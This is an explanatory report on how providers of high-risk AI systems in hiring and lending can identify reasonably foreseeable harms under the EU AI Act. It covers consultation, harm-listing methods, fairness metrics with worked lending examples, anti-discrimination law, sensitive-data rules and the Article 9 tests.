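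Providers should also search for incidents involving other types of product. The algorithm in the court case about workers' absences was not a tool for ranking job applicants, but it did not distinguish between reasons for missing work. The warehouse model may have the same fault and treat an employee who left because of a long illness in the same way as one who simply stopped coming. For each incident, the provider should write down the cause in general terms and check whether its own system has something similar.

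AESIA also mentions a study of Facebook job advertisements, which a search for recruitment software might miss. The study found that 85% of the people who saw advertisements for supermarket cashiers were women. This disparity arose before anyone applied, so an employer could not have traced it to a ranking tool by comparing its male and female applicants.

Incident databases are a poor guide to how common a harm is. Journalists tend to report large, visible failures at well-known organisations, while a small disadvantage in thousands of interest rates may never be reported. The lack of an entry is therefore weak evidence that a system is safe. The Act requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities but does not require anyone to publish each report.

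### Consulting the people affected

People who have been through a selection process may know about harms that neither engineers nor journalists have noticed. A warehouse worker could explain that agencies often hire people on a series of short contracts, which look like repeated resignations on a CV. A wheelchair user might point out that the question about driving licences comes before any question about adapted vehicles.

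Article 9 does not mention consultation. The draft standard defines it as seeking views before making a decision. According to the sample at iTeh Standards, the definition describes consultation as useful for evaluating risks and setting criteria for acceptable risk, but does not mention finding hazards. AESIA recommends consultation at every stage of risk management and suggests surveys and involving users in tests, but its worked example shows no employee contributing a harm to the list.

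It makes sense for a provider to consult people the system could affect before the list of harms is finished. People who see only a finished list can say which harms seem serious, but they are less likely to describe one that is missing. The provider should ask about their experience rather than the software. In hiring, "What has an employer misunderstood about your CV?" will probably produce more useful answers than "What are the risks of algorithmic ranking?" Rejected applicants are particularly important to consult, but they are also the hardest to reach.

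When a provider cannot reach enough of these people itself, it can approach trade unions, disability organisations or migrant advice centres. The draft standard calls such representatives "proxies", a different meaning from proxies in a model's inputs. These organisations usually know about many cases, but they may know less about people who never ask for help.

Guidance written for deployers can also help providers, such as the guide to fundamental rights impact assessments that the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law published with the Danish Institute for Human Rights in December 2025. According to ETUC, the guide covers involving potentially affected people, their representatives and experts in fundamental rights. ETUC also describes a report by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, for which researchers interviewed providers, deployers and experts in areas including education and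 employment. A provider could take candidate harms from the report, but those interviews would not replace talking to applicants affected by its own system.

### Lists written by language models

A language model can produce a hundred possible harms in a minute. Researchers have tested whether such lists are useful.

In *AHA!*, Buçinca, Pham, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) combined common problems in AI systems with the different people a system might affect. They turned each combination into a short, unfinished story and asked crowd workers and a language model to complete it with a harm. Across five scenarios, they collected 4,113 examples of possible harms. The crowd workers and the model together supplied more varied examples than either did alone.

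The researchers also interviewed nine professionals who work on responsible AI. The participants found harms and affected groups that they believed they would have missed without the tool. Some disagreed about whether to use it at the start or only as a later check, and the researchers noted that the difficulty could shift from thinking of harms to reviewing them. The tool listed an average of about 820 harms for each of the five scenarios. At two minutes per harm, a reviewer would need more than 27 hours per scenario.

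*Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni, Wilcox and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that helps people identify possible harms while they write instructions for an AI application. It shows news reports about related incidents and uses a language model to suggest uses, affected people and harms, which the person can edit. In a study with 42 people who build AI prototypes, participants were better at identifying harms on their own after using the tool, so the benefit did not depend entirely on accepting the model's suggestions.

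In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi, Zhao, Khastgir and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT on STPA, using an automatic emergency brake and a system for managing electricity demand. They judged ChatGPT too unreliable to use without human intervention, but found that it could outperform human experts when people carefully designed how they worked with it.

These studies used models that are now several generations old. Current models would probably produce better lists, but a provider would still have to decide which suggestions apply to its system. The quality of the list also depends on the purpose statement. If the statement is detailed, the provider can ask about one guide word or one group of applicants at a time, which makes the answers easier to review.

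Many providers may use the same few models to list harms, so a harm that one model tends to omit may be missing from every list made with it. Each provider's staff should therefore write their own list before they see the model's.

### How well the methods work

Research has produced more evidence that people can apply the safety-engineering techniques to AI than that the resulting lists of harms are complete. In *From Plane Crashes to Algorithmic Harm*, Rismani, Shelby, Smart and colleagues (2023) interviewed 30 people in the AI industry about their current practices and their first reactions to FMEA and STPA. They concluded that both techniques could suitably structure the search for social and ethical risks but would be difficult to fit into the industry's fast pace of work. The study recorded opinions, so it cannot show how many harms either technique would find.

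In *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), Rismani and colleagues applied both techniques to the development of text-to-image systems. They found technical, social and ethical problems, many of them by examining how models, users and development teams interact. In *From Silos to Systems* (2024), Rismani, Dobbe and Moon tried STPA on three kinds of AI, including a simple statistical model of the type many scoring systems use, and found that the main steps worked with a few adaptations. Mylius applied STPA to a scenario involving an advanced AI system in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) and found causes that a less structured analysis might miss. The researchers did the analysis themselves in all three studies, so it is unclear how well ordinary product teams would do it.

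Studies in healthcare come closer to testing whether the lists are complete. In *Is failure mode and effect analysis reliable?*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2009) had two hospital teams separately use FMEA to examine how staff gave patients the same two antibiotics. Only 17% of the failures appeared on both teams' lists.

*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson, Colligan and colleagues, 2014) compared a healthcare version of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) with a structured "what if" discussion at a clinic for patients taking blood thinners. FMEA identified 72 risks and the discussion 61, but each method missed more than half of what the other found. Neither list overlapped much with the risks the clinic already knew about from staff interviews, management discussions and investigations of past problems.

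Both studies were small and looked at hospitals rather than hiring tools, but the results suggest that one team using one method will miss a lot. For a provider with limited time, two short analyses by different people are probably better than one thorough analysis. For the warehouse tool, a guide-word session with recruiters, an STPA diagram and a few conversations with applicants would be a sensible combination.

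None of these AI studies compared predicted harms with harms that later occurred. They measured how many harms people listed, how varied the harms were, or how useful participants found the process. A long and varied list could still omit a harm that later affects thousands of applicants.

Providers are well placed to collect the missing evidence. Before release, a provider can save a dated copy of its full list, including the harms it later removes, and note which method identified each harm. It can compare the list with the complaints and test results from post-market monitoring. After a few products, it would know which methods had identified the harms that occurred.

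## How intended use produces unequal outcomes, and how to measure it

A provider that has listed possible harms still needs to find out which are real and how large they are. This requires understanding how a system that works as designed can disadvantage a group, and then measuring the difference in outcomes between groups.

### Six causes of disparity

Removing sex or ethnic origin from a model's inputs achieves little if other inputs are proxies that carry the same information. A provider should be wary of any input that reflects where people live, what language they speak or when they stopped work to care for someone. It can also test all the inputs together by training a second model to predict the protected characteristic from them. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) did this with a widely used census dataset in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*. Given one random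 woman and one random man, their model correctly identified which was which about 93% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Another cause is the label, the outcome a model learns to predict, such as "defaulted" or "stayed for a year". A label can be unfair if it records someone's opinion of a person, or an event that depends on how others treated that person. The provider should therefore look closely at any purpose statement that mentions managers' ratings, past hiring decisions or teachers' marks.

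To test how much labels matter, Ceccon and colleagues deliberately corrupted training data and tested the resulting models on unaltered data. One model, which predicted who in the census data had a high income, recognised high-earning men more often than high-earning women, by 8 percentage points. When the researchers relabelled a fifth of the high-earning women in the training data as low earners, the gap grew to 21 points. In two datasets whose inputs revealed less about the protected characteristic, even relabelling every successful member of the disadvantaged group made no statistically significant difference. A model cannot easily apply a bias to a group it cannot identify, so biased labels are most dangerous when the inputs also contain strong proxies for the protected characteristic.

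Having little data on a group had less effect than many people assume. When the researchers removed the disadvantaged group from the training data altogether, the gap grew significantly in only two of eight combinations of dataset and protected characteristic. Most of these tests used simple models and tables of data, in which similar patterns may well hold for both groups. One of the two exceptions involved chest images, so a tool that analyses speech or handwriting may depend more on having examples from every group. A group that is named in the purpose statement but barely present in the data is a warning sign.

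A single cut-off magnifies small differences in scores, as with the recruiter who reads only 30 applications, and a stricter cut-off magnifies them more. Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves with the same spread, but one group's average is lower by 0.3 standard deviations, the usual measure of spread. If an employer invites everyone who scores above the higher group's average, it invites 50% of that group and 38% of the other. If it raises the cut-off until only 5% of the higher group qualify, 2.6% of the other group do. The lower group's chance of an invitation, relative to the higher group's, falls from about three-quarters to about half, although the model has not changed. A provider should expect this problem whenever the purpose involves many applicants and few places. A strict cut-off can also produce unequal outcomes for groups with equal averages. If the inputs contain little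 information about people who trained abroad, most of them will get middling scores and few will reach the cut-off.

Feedback can then make the disparity last in lending, as it can with the warehouse tool, because a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Higher interest can add to the problem by making a borrower more likely to default, which seems to confirm the original score. Providers should check for these effects if they have outcomes only for people the system favoured, or if they plan to retrain the model on their customers' results.

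The effect on people also depends on the deployer's rule for acting on a score. A warning that a student may fail could lead to free tutoring, in which case the students who lose out are those the system misses, or to exclusion from a course, in which case they are those it flags wrongly. If the purpose statement describes the score but not the action that follows, the provider cannot tell which errors to worry about.

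### A worked example

A hypothetical lender's model sorts applicants into a low-risk band, charged 6% interest, and a high-risk band, charged 12%. The provider tests it on 1,000 past borrowers from group A and 1,000 from group B. In group A, 100 people defaulted, and in group B, 200 did, so the groups' default rates, called base rates, are 10% and 20%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk band, repaid | 760 | 380 |
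| Low-risk band, defaulted | 40 | 20 |
| High-risk band, repaid | 140 | 420 |
| High-risk band, defaulted | 60 | 180 |

The provider can calculate the main measures from these counts. "Selection" here means getting the 6% rate, and a "positive" is someone the model puts in the high-risk band.

| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Low-risk band ÷ everyone | 800 ÷ 1,000 = 80% | 400 ÷ 1,000 = 40% |
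| False positive rate | Repaid but in high-risk band ÷ all who repaid | 140 ÷ 900 = 15.6% | 420 ÷ 800 = 52.5% |
| False negative rate | Defaulted but in low-risk band ÷ all who defaulted | 40 ÷ 100 = 40% | 20 ÷ 200 = 10% |
| Calibration, low-risk band | Defaulted ÷ everyone in the band | 40 ÷ 800 = 5% | 20 ÷ 400 = 5% |
| Calibration, high-risk band | Defaulted ÷ everyone in the band | 60 ÷ 200 = 30% | 180 ÷ 600 = 30% |

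**Selection rates.** The ratio of selection rates is the lower rate divided by the higher one, in this case 40% ÷ 80% = 0.5. Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, US employment regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, though a smaller difference can also count if it is both statistically and practically significant (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024).

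The ratio can mislead when most people succeed. If a bank accepts 95% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio is about 0.95, which looks close to equal, but the second group is twice as likely to be refused. Providers should calculate the ratio for the bad outcome as well.

The rule has never bound European providers, and its future in the United States is uncertain. In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the employment regulator's guidelines on unequal outcomes were unconstitutional. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) explains that the opinion lacks the force of law and that employers can still be liable. The regulator has since asked the White House to review a proposal to withdraw decades-old guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

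**Error rates.** More than half of the reliable borrowers in group B pay the higher price, compared with fewer than one in six in group A. In hiring, "positive" usually means a suitable candidate, so the error that harms applicants is the false negative. Describing each error in words, such as "reliable borrowers who pay the higher price", is safer than relying on the technical names.

A credit score is **calibrated by group** if people with the same score default at the same rate, whichever group they belong to. This model is calibrated, because in every group 5% of people in the low-risk band and 30% of those in the high-risk band default.

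**Price difference at equal risk** is the average price group B pays minus the average price group A pays at a given level of risk. Nobody can observe an individual's true risk, so the provider has to choose a substitute. If it compares people in the same band, the difference is zero. If it compares people who repaid, group A paid 6.93% on average and group B paid 9.15%. That difference of 2.2 percentage points is about €220 a year on a €10,000 loan.

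Neither comparison is conclusive. The first relies on the score that the provider is trying to check. The second may exaggerate the unfairness, because some people who repaid were risky borrowers who got lucky, and group B probably contains more of them.

Miscalibration is stronger evidence. Suppose the model that penalises career breaks predicts a 12% risk of default for a set of men and women, and 12% of the men default but only 8% of the women. Those women are paying for a 12% risk when their actual default rate is 8%. The provider can estimate the overcharge by comparing their price with the price paid by a group of men who default at the same 8% rate.

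These formulas assume two possible outcomes, but many systems have more, such as five grades or several price tiers. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026) warn in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* that merging categories can hide disparities. An exam-marking tool could pass equal shares of two groups while giving one mostly As and the other mostly Cs, so its provider should compare the two groups' shares of every grade.

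### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

The provider might hope to equalise the error rates in the example while keeping the model calibrated. In general, it cannot.

The conflict became well known through COMPAS, an American tool that estimates whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. The developer replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that such a rating produces unequal error rates when the groups reoffend at different rates, as they did in the COMPAS data (51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants).

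Her proof uses the positive predictive value (PPV), which in the lending example is the share of people in the high-risk band who default. Let p be a group's base rate, FPR its false positive rate and FNR its false negative rate. People who default and are in the high-risk band make up p × (1 − FNR) of the group. People who repay but are in that band make up (1 − p) × FPR. Dividing the second quantity by the first must give (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV, so:

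FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the model flags no reliable borrowers or no defaulters. In the example, the formula gives 0.1/0.9 × 0.7/0.3 × 0.6 = 15.6% for group A and 0.2/0.8 × 0.7/0.3 × 0.9 = 52.5% for group B, which matches the table.

Chouldechova also calculated the effect of these errors when a high-risk rating brings a heavier penalty. The gap between the two groups' average penalties equals the difference between the heavier and lighter penalties, multiplied by the difference in how often each group receives the heavier one. For reliable borrowers, that is (12 − 6) × (52.5% − 15.6%), or 2.2 percentage points of interest. The bank could therefore halve the gap by halving the surcharge, without changing the model.

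With more than two bands, a calibrated score can still have different PPVs at a given cut-off, so this proof does not cover every case. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores with any number of levels. They considered three conditions:

- the score is calibrated within each group;
- people who repay have the same average score in both groups;
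- people who default have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. Let x be the average score of people who repay and y the average score of people who default. If the score is calibrated, the average over a whole group equals its base rate p, so (1 − p)x + py = p. For group A, with a base rate of 10%, this simplifies to x = (1 − y)/9. For group B, with 20%, it simplifies to x = (1 − y)/4. Both equations can be true only if y = 1 and x = 0, which means the model gives every future defaulter a score of 100% and everyone else zero.

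Kleinberg and colleagues showed that the three conditions can hold together, even approximately, only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect, so a provider cannot avoid the conflict by accepting small violations. The result also applies to loan officers who estimate risk by hand.

Suppose the provider switches to a model with equal error rates. In both groups, it wrongly flags 20% of reliable borrowers and misses 30% of defaulters. In the high-risk band, 28% of people from group A default (70 out of 250), compared with 47% from group B (140 out of 300). Everyone in the band pays 12%, so group A now has grounds to complain that its members pay the same rate despite defaulting less often.

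The provider therefore has to choose the measure that fits the system's purpose and report the others alongside it. Calibration is a sensible minimum for a price that is supposed to reflect risk. When employers are filling a few jobs, how often suitable people from each group are not selected matters more.

Calibration and error rates are also only as reliable as the labels used to calculate them. If managers used to push out pregnant workers, a model that correctly predicts those departures will look well calibrated. Selection rates do not depend on labels, so the provider should check them even when every other result looks good.

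### How small samples hide a gap

Suppose an employer's tool selects 40% of applicants without disabilities but only 30% of disabled applicants. The ratio is 0.75, which fails the four-fifths test. If the provider's test data include only 20 disabled applicants, the tool will select six of them on average. But in about 23% of such tests, it will select eight or more by chance, and the provider will see no disadvantage.

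A small sample can also produce a false alarm. If the tool selects 40% of both groups, a sample of 20 will still fall below the four-fifths threshold in 25% of tests. The simulations in *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact* often produced false alarms when the groups did not differ, and adding tests of statistical significance removed many of them. The Code of Federal Regulations makes an exception for differences based on small numbers that are not statistically significant.

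However, a significance test does not solve the first problem. The provider would need a little over 200 disabled applicants, even with 1,000 others for comparison, to have an 80% chance of detecting the real gap between 40% and 30%. With fewer, "no significant difference" may only mean that the sample was too small.

This happens with real data too. Ceccon and colleagues used a well-known German credit dataset of 1,000 people and tested on a tenth of it. Each test would have included only about 11 borrowers aged 25 or under with good credit. The model recognised good borrowers in this age group 7 percentage points less often than older ones on average, but the standard deviation of that gap across ten runs was 13 points.

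A model can treat women and men equally overall, and ethnic groups equally overall, while putting women from one ethnic group at a disadvantage. Detecting this requires testing combinations of characteristics, which makes samples smaller still. Two sexes, four age bands and six ethnic groups make 48 combinations, so a test set of 1,000 people would average about 21 people per combination. Grazioso and colleagues note that many such subgroups are too small for reliable estimates.

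A provider can collect extra test cases for small groups or pool results from several customers. It should also report the range of gaps that its data cannot rule out. If that range includes a serious disadvantage, the provider should keep the harm in the risk catalogue as unresolved.

### When a disparity is indirect discrimination

EU law distinguishes two main forms of discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, such as rejecting applicants because they are women. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule or practice would put people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. Most unfair scores raise the question of indirect discrimination, because the model's inputs look neutral.

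As Grazioso and colleagues point out, the word "would" means nobody needs to have suffered the disadvantage yet. A provider can therefore look for indirect discrimination before release, using the same tests it needs for its risk catalogue.

Protection against discrimination varies by characteristic and setting. Directive 2000/43 covers racial and ethnic origin in employment, education and access to services. Directive 2000/78 covers religion, disability, age and sexual orientation, but only in employment and vocational training. Separate directives cover sex discrimination at work and in access to goods and services, including loans. National laws may go further, so a provider has to check the laws of the countries named in its purpose statement.

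A disparity can be enough to start a case. If a claimant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the burden of proof shifts to the defendant, often the bank or the employer, whose defence may depend on the provider's records.

The defendant can still justify a practice that produces a disparity, so the disparity alone does not prove unlawful discrimination. Predicting default, for example, is a legitimate aim, and the input that penalises career breaks may help to achieve it, but it is harder to show that the input is necessary. If the provider retrains the model without the input and the predictions are almost as accurate, the bank will struggle to defend the higher prices. If accuracy falls sharply and no fairer substitute exists, the bank's case is much stronger. Providers should run this comparison while they are still developing the model, when they can act on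 the result.

*Co-designing for Compliance* (2026), which studies fairness monitoring in hiring, explains that a court may find discrimination even if a system appears fair by a particular measure, because the assessment depends on all the circumstances. EU law also has no threshold like the four-fifths rule for deciding when a gap between groups is small enough.

Providers often compare only people who are alike in some relevant way, such as applicants with the same qualifications. This can be reasonable, but Grazioso and colleagues warn that it may conceal a disparity if the factor held constant is a proxy. For example, if the lender compares only women and men with equally long unbroken careers, much of the gap will disappear because the comparison holds its cause constant.

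Some remedies create new legal risks. A provider could equalise error rates by setting a different cut-off for each sex, but a man could then claim direct discrimination if he was refused a loan and a woman with the same score was approved. EU law allows fewer exceptions for direct discrimination than for indirect discrimination. Changing the inputs or correcting the labels is usually safer.

### Article 10 and sensitive data

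Article 10(2)(f) of the Act requires providers to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to unlawful discrimination. This applies especially when a system's outputs influence its future inputs, the feedback problem described above. Point (g) requires measures to detect, prevent and mitigate the biases they find. The Act does not specify a method for measuring bias, so providers have to choose their own methods and explain them.

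Because the duty concerns the data, the provider should check who created the labels, which inputs act as proxies and how many people from each group the data include, as well as comparing the finished model's results. AESIA's *Practical guides for compliance with the Artificial Intelligence Act* include one on data governance, though the agency planned to update its guides after the 2026 amendment.

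To compare groups, a provider has to know who belongs to them. Data protection law gives extra protection to "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, health, religion and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. The lender's provider can therefore use data on sex under the ordinary data protection rules to check whether women pay more, and it has no good reason to omit that test.

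For the special categories, the European Parliament and Council moved the existing permission from Article 10(5) to a new Article 4a. Providers of high-risk systems may process such data only as far as strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and must meet six conditions:

- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively;
- technical measures limit re-use and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes;
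- only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls;
- no other party receives or can access the data;
- the provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or when the retention period ends if that is sooner;
- its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

The amendment extends this permission to deployers, and to providers of other AI systems, but does not oblige them to look for bias. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Commission had proposed a looser test of "necessary" processing, but Parliament and the Council insisted on "strictly necessary". But EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, argues in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the amendment as a whole weakens or complicates the safeguards for sensitive data.

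An employer may know which applicants are disabled, while the provider has the model and the expertise to test it. Article 4a lets each of them process the data, but its ban on sharing appears to prevent the employer from sending its records to the provider. The employer could run the provider's test itself and return only totals for each group, provided that the groups are large enough to keep individuals anonymous. Applicants' ethnic origin can also be guessed from their names, but the guesses probably need the same protection and will sometimes be wrong.

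If a provider corrects a bias, deletes the data and retrains its model a year later, it cannot use the old records to check whether the bias has returned. It can keep the overall results and the test code, but it should plan from the start how to obtain new data lawfully for the next version.

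## Deciding which harms are reasonably foreseeable

After the guide-word sessions, the interviews and the first tests, the provider of the warehouse tool may have several hundred possible harms on its list. It cannot study them all in depth, and the Act does not require it to. Article 9 contains three tests that the provider can apply to each harm:

| Test | Question | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
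| Foreseeability, Article 9(2)(a) | Would a reasonable search show that the tool could cause this harm in its intended use? | Remove the harm and record why |
| Control, Article 9(3) | Could the provider reasonably reduce the risk through design, development or technical information? | Remove the harm and record why |
| Acceptability, Article 9(5) | Is the risk that remains after the provider's measures acceptable? | Reduce the risk further, or do not release the tool |

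Providers use only the foreseeability and control tests to remove harms from the catalogue. A harm whose remaining risk is acceptable stays in it, with a note of how much risk remains and why the provider accepted it.

### Unlikely and expensive harms are still foreseeable

Suppose the provider suspects that the tool gives low scores to people who left a job because of a long illness. One engineer wants to drop this harm because few applicants have such a gap in their CV, and another because retraining the model would cost €80,000. The harm is still reasonably foreseeable, since both engineers have already foreseen it. Its rarity affects the size of the risk, which the provider estimates later, and the cost of retraining affects what the provider does about it.

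When the provider drops the harm at this point, nobody tests for it, warns employers about it in the instructions, or looks for it after release. If the harm had stayed on the list, the provider might have discovered that stopping the model from reading the length of gaps would cost €2,000.

A harm can also seem rare only because of how the provider counts it. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, point out that a probability depends on the event it describes. Suppose each applicant has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrongly denied an interview because of a work gap caused by illness. An employer with 5,000 applicants a year will wrongly exclude five people on average, and has a 99% chance of excluding at least one.

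To treat a harm on the list as foreseeable, the provider needs a credible account of how the tool could cause it in ordinary use. It is not enough that somebody has thought of the harm. If a reasonable investigation finds no way the tool could cause the harm, or only one that depends on a string of unrelated accidents, the provider can remove it from the list. The Act does not set a minimum probability.

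Article 9(2)(a) also covers "known" risks, which the word "reasonably" does not limit. A provider that has seen a harm in its own test results cannot argue that a reasonable search would have missed it.

### How "foreseeable" became "reasonably foreseeable"

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act required providers to identify "known and foreseeable risks", without limiting how thoroughly they had to search. In 2022 the Council, which represents the member states, proposed covering only the foreseeable risks "most likely to occur", which would have let providers ignore less likely ones. Parliament preferred "reasonably foreseeable" in 2023, and its wording became law instead of the Council's.

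They also changed the duty to reduce risks. The proposal would have required providers to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible" through design, whereas Article 9(5) requires them to do so "in as far as technically feasible". Parliament wanted to add a reasonableness test to the judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable, but the final text leaves it out.

Article 9 requires providers to look for "reasonably foreseeable" risks, but Annex IV still requires them to document "foreseeable unintended outcomes", without the word "reasonably". It makes more sense to read the two provisions together, because a provider cannot document a harm that a reasonable search would not have revealed. A literal reader could still conclude that the documentation must cover more harms than the search. A provider that also records the harms it excluded is well placed to comply under either reading.

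The Act does not define "reasonably". Legal scholars often borrow the standard from tort law, which deals with compensation for wrongful harm, and ask what a prudent and informed person would have done in the provider's place. On this view, a software company that has never employed warehouse staff cannot excuse a gap in its list by saying that its programmers knew nothing about shift work, because they could have asked someone who did.

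### When to stop searching

Some scholars give "reasonable" an economic meaning. In their view, the provider must keep searching for risks as long as the expected benefit of searching further is greater than the cost.

Suppose an audit of how the warehouse tool treats disabled applicants would cost €40,000. The provider estimates that the audit has a 10% chance of revealing a correctable fault, and that correcting it would avert €600,000 of harm. The expected benefit is €60,000, so the provider should pay for the audit. If a second audit at the same price had only a 4% chance of finding another fault of that size, its expected benefit would be €24,000 and the provider could stop. An audit at this price breaks even when the chance of finding such a fault is about 6.7%.

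One advantage of this approach is that it explains why a provider may stop even though another month of work might always reveal something. Another is that it makes the provider count the harm to applicants as well as its own losses. If the provider counted only the €50,000 it might pay in legal costs, the expected benefit of the first audit would be just €5,000.

But the provider has to guess the 10% before investigating. Gasiola and colleagues warn that a company could exploit this uncertainty by collecting little data, because a harm that never appears in the data can seem to have zero probability. Since a small sample can miss a real problem, a cautious provider would use the highest plausible probability. Gasiola and colleagues recommend asking for estimates under more than one interpretation of probability.

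### Rights without an agreed price

The provider also has to put a value on the harm. Suppose it expects the fault to make 200 disabled applicants miss out on a job, and values each loss at €3,000 in wages before the person finds other work, which gives the total of €600,000. If the same 200 people were applying for part-time jobs at half the pay, the provider would value the harm at €300,000, and the expected benefit of the audit would fall to €30,000. The provider could then skip the audit, so these applicants would get less protection from discrimination because they earn less.

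Using court awards does not solve the problem, because damages compensate one person for a past breach and do not set a price at which companies may risk more breaches. Gasiola and colleagues mention a case in which an EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully transferred outside the EU. At €400 for each of the 200 applicants, the expected benefit of the audit would be only €8,000. In its impact assessment for the Act, the Commission concluded that it could not express the effects on fundamental rights in money.

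Supporters of the economic reading accept much of this criticism. They suggest that the provider calculate what it can measure and explain the rest in words, and that senior management make and document the final judgement. This is sensible, but it means the calculation no longer determines whether the search was reasonable.

The calculation works better for comparing two ways of looking for the same harm. If the €40,000 audit has a 10% chance of finding the fault, and interviewing rejected applicants for €10,000 has an 8% chance, the provider should start with the interviews, and it can decide this without putting a price on equal treatment.

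A provider also needs to decide which harms to investigate first. The simplest method is to rank them by expected risk, which is each harm's probability multiplied by its severity. Like the risk priority numbers in FMEA, this ranking can put a minor harm ahead of a grave one.

Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act implies a "severity-first" approach, in which an assessor judges severity before probability. They point out that the Act bans some uses of AI because those uses interfere so badly with people's rights, however low the probability of harm. Their argument is mainly about how the law sorts systems into risk classes, but a provider can use the same order for its list. The provider should count the number of people affected as part of severity, so that it does not overlook a small surcharge on thousands of loans.

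### Harms the provider cannot change

Read literally, Article 9(3) does not require the provider to identify risks that it cannot reasonably reduce. But the provider cannot tell whether it could reduce a risk until it has identified that risk, so it has to search for risks before applying the control test.

Few harms fail this test, because a harm stays on the list if the provider can reduce it just by giving technical information. Even if retraining the model is too expensive, the provider can tell employers that the tool may undervalue applicants with gaps in their work history due to illness, and advise them to read some applications that score below the cut-off. Whether that advice would reduce the risk enough is a question for the acceptability test.

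Some harms have one cause that the provider controls and another that it does not. Parents may miss out on a warehouse job because the work starts at five in the morning, which the provider cannot change. But if the tool also gives parents lower scores for daytime jobs, the provider can correct that. It should split the harm into two entries and remove only the one about the early start.

### What makes the remaining risk acceptable

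Scholars disagree about how far Article 9(5) requires providers to go. Suppose a change to the tool would cost €100,000 and prevent an expected €60,000 of harm. The main readings give different answers:

| Reading | When the provider must act | The €100,000 change |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit | The measure prevents more harm than it costs | Not required |
| "As low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), a principle from safety regulation | The cost is not grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk | Probably required |
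| Technical feasibility, read strictly | The change is technically possible | Required |

The strict reading fits the words "in as far as technically feasible", but it would make cost irrelevant even when a change brought almost no benefit. Defenders of the cost-benefit reading point out that the legislators removed "as far as possible" and the Act also aims to support innovation. ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") is a compromise that favours the people at risk, but the Act does not mention it, and ALARP's "grossly disproportionate" is hardly easier to measure than "acceptable".

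Henry Fraser and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino, who analysed the proposal before the Act became law, considered its "as far as possible" standard unworkable. They preferred Parliament's approach, which relied on reasonableness and allowed providers to consider costs and benefits. They also called for guidance from regulators and meaningful input from the people affected, so that companies would not make these judgements alone. The final text allows more flexibility, but Article 9 still does not require providers to consult anyone outside the company.

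Commentators also disagree about whether a useful system may carry more risk. EU rules on medical devices expressly let manufacturers weigh a device's risks against its benefits to patients. Martin Ebers, a legal scholar who has criticised the Act for neglecting the benefits of AI, argues that Article 9 does not allow a similar comparison. Supporters of the economic reading disagree. They would first compare the cost of each measure with the harm it prevents, then accept somewhat more remaining risk in a system of great value to society.

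Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act as a whole weighs possible harm against a system's legitimate purpose, and the reduction in risk against the burden of regulation. They add that when a system interferes with the core of a fundamental right, the harm always outweighs the purpose.

Ebers's reading seems safer for hiring and lending. A patient who accepts a risky treatment may also benefit from it. The warehouse tool's benefit is the time it saves the employer, and an unfairly rejected applicant gains nothing. If the remaining disparity is unlawful discrimination, the tool's usefulness does not make the disparity lawful.

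The provider has to judge the overall risk as well as each hazard. Suppose it accepts deductions of two points each for a career break, a foreign qualification and being unavailable on Saturdays. Each deduction may look tolerable, but an applicant with all three loses six points and may fall well below the cut-off.

What counts as acceptable can also change. Article 8 requires providers to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art, so a gap that nobody could close in 2026 may become unacceptable once other companies know how to close it. The draft European standard is unlikely to set a figure for an acceptable gap, because it has to cover every kind of high-risk system.

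### Rating each right separately

Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor in Turin, offers a way to assess harm without assigning it a monetary value. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) sets out the main elements of a template for assessing how an AI system affects people's rights. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a note, dated May 2026, that Mantelero prepared for the Commission's research directorate.

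The assessor takes one right at a time, judging likelihood by how probable the harm is and how many people it could reach, and severity by how serious the harm would be and how hard it would be to put right. The assessor then rates the risk to that right as low, medium, high or very high. The method does not turn the ratings into numbers or average them across rights.

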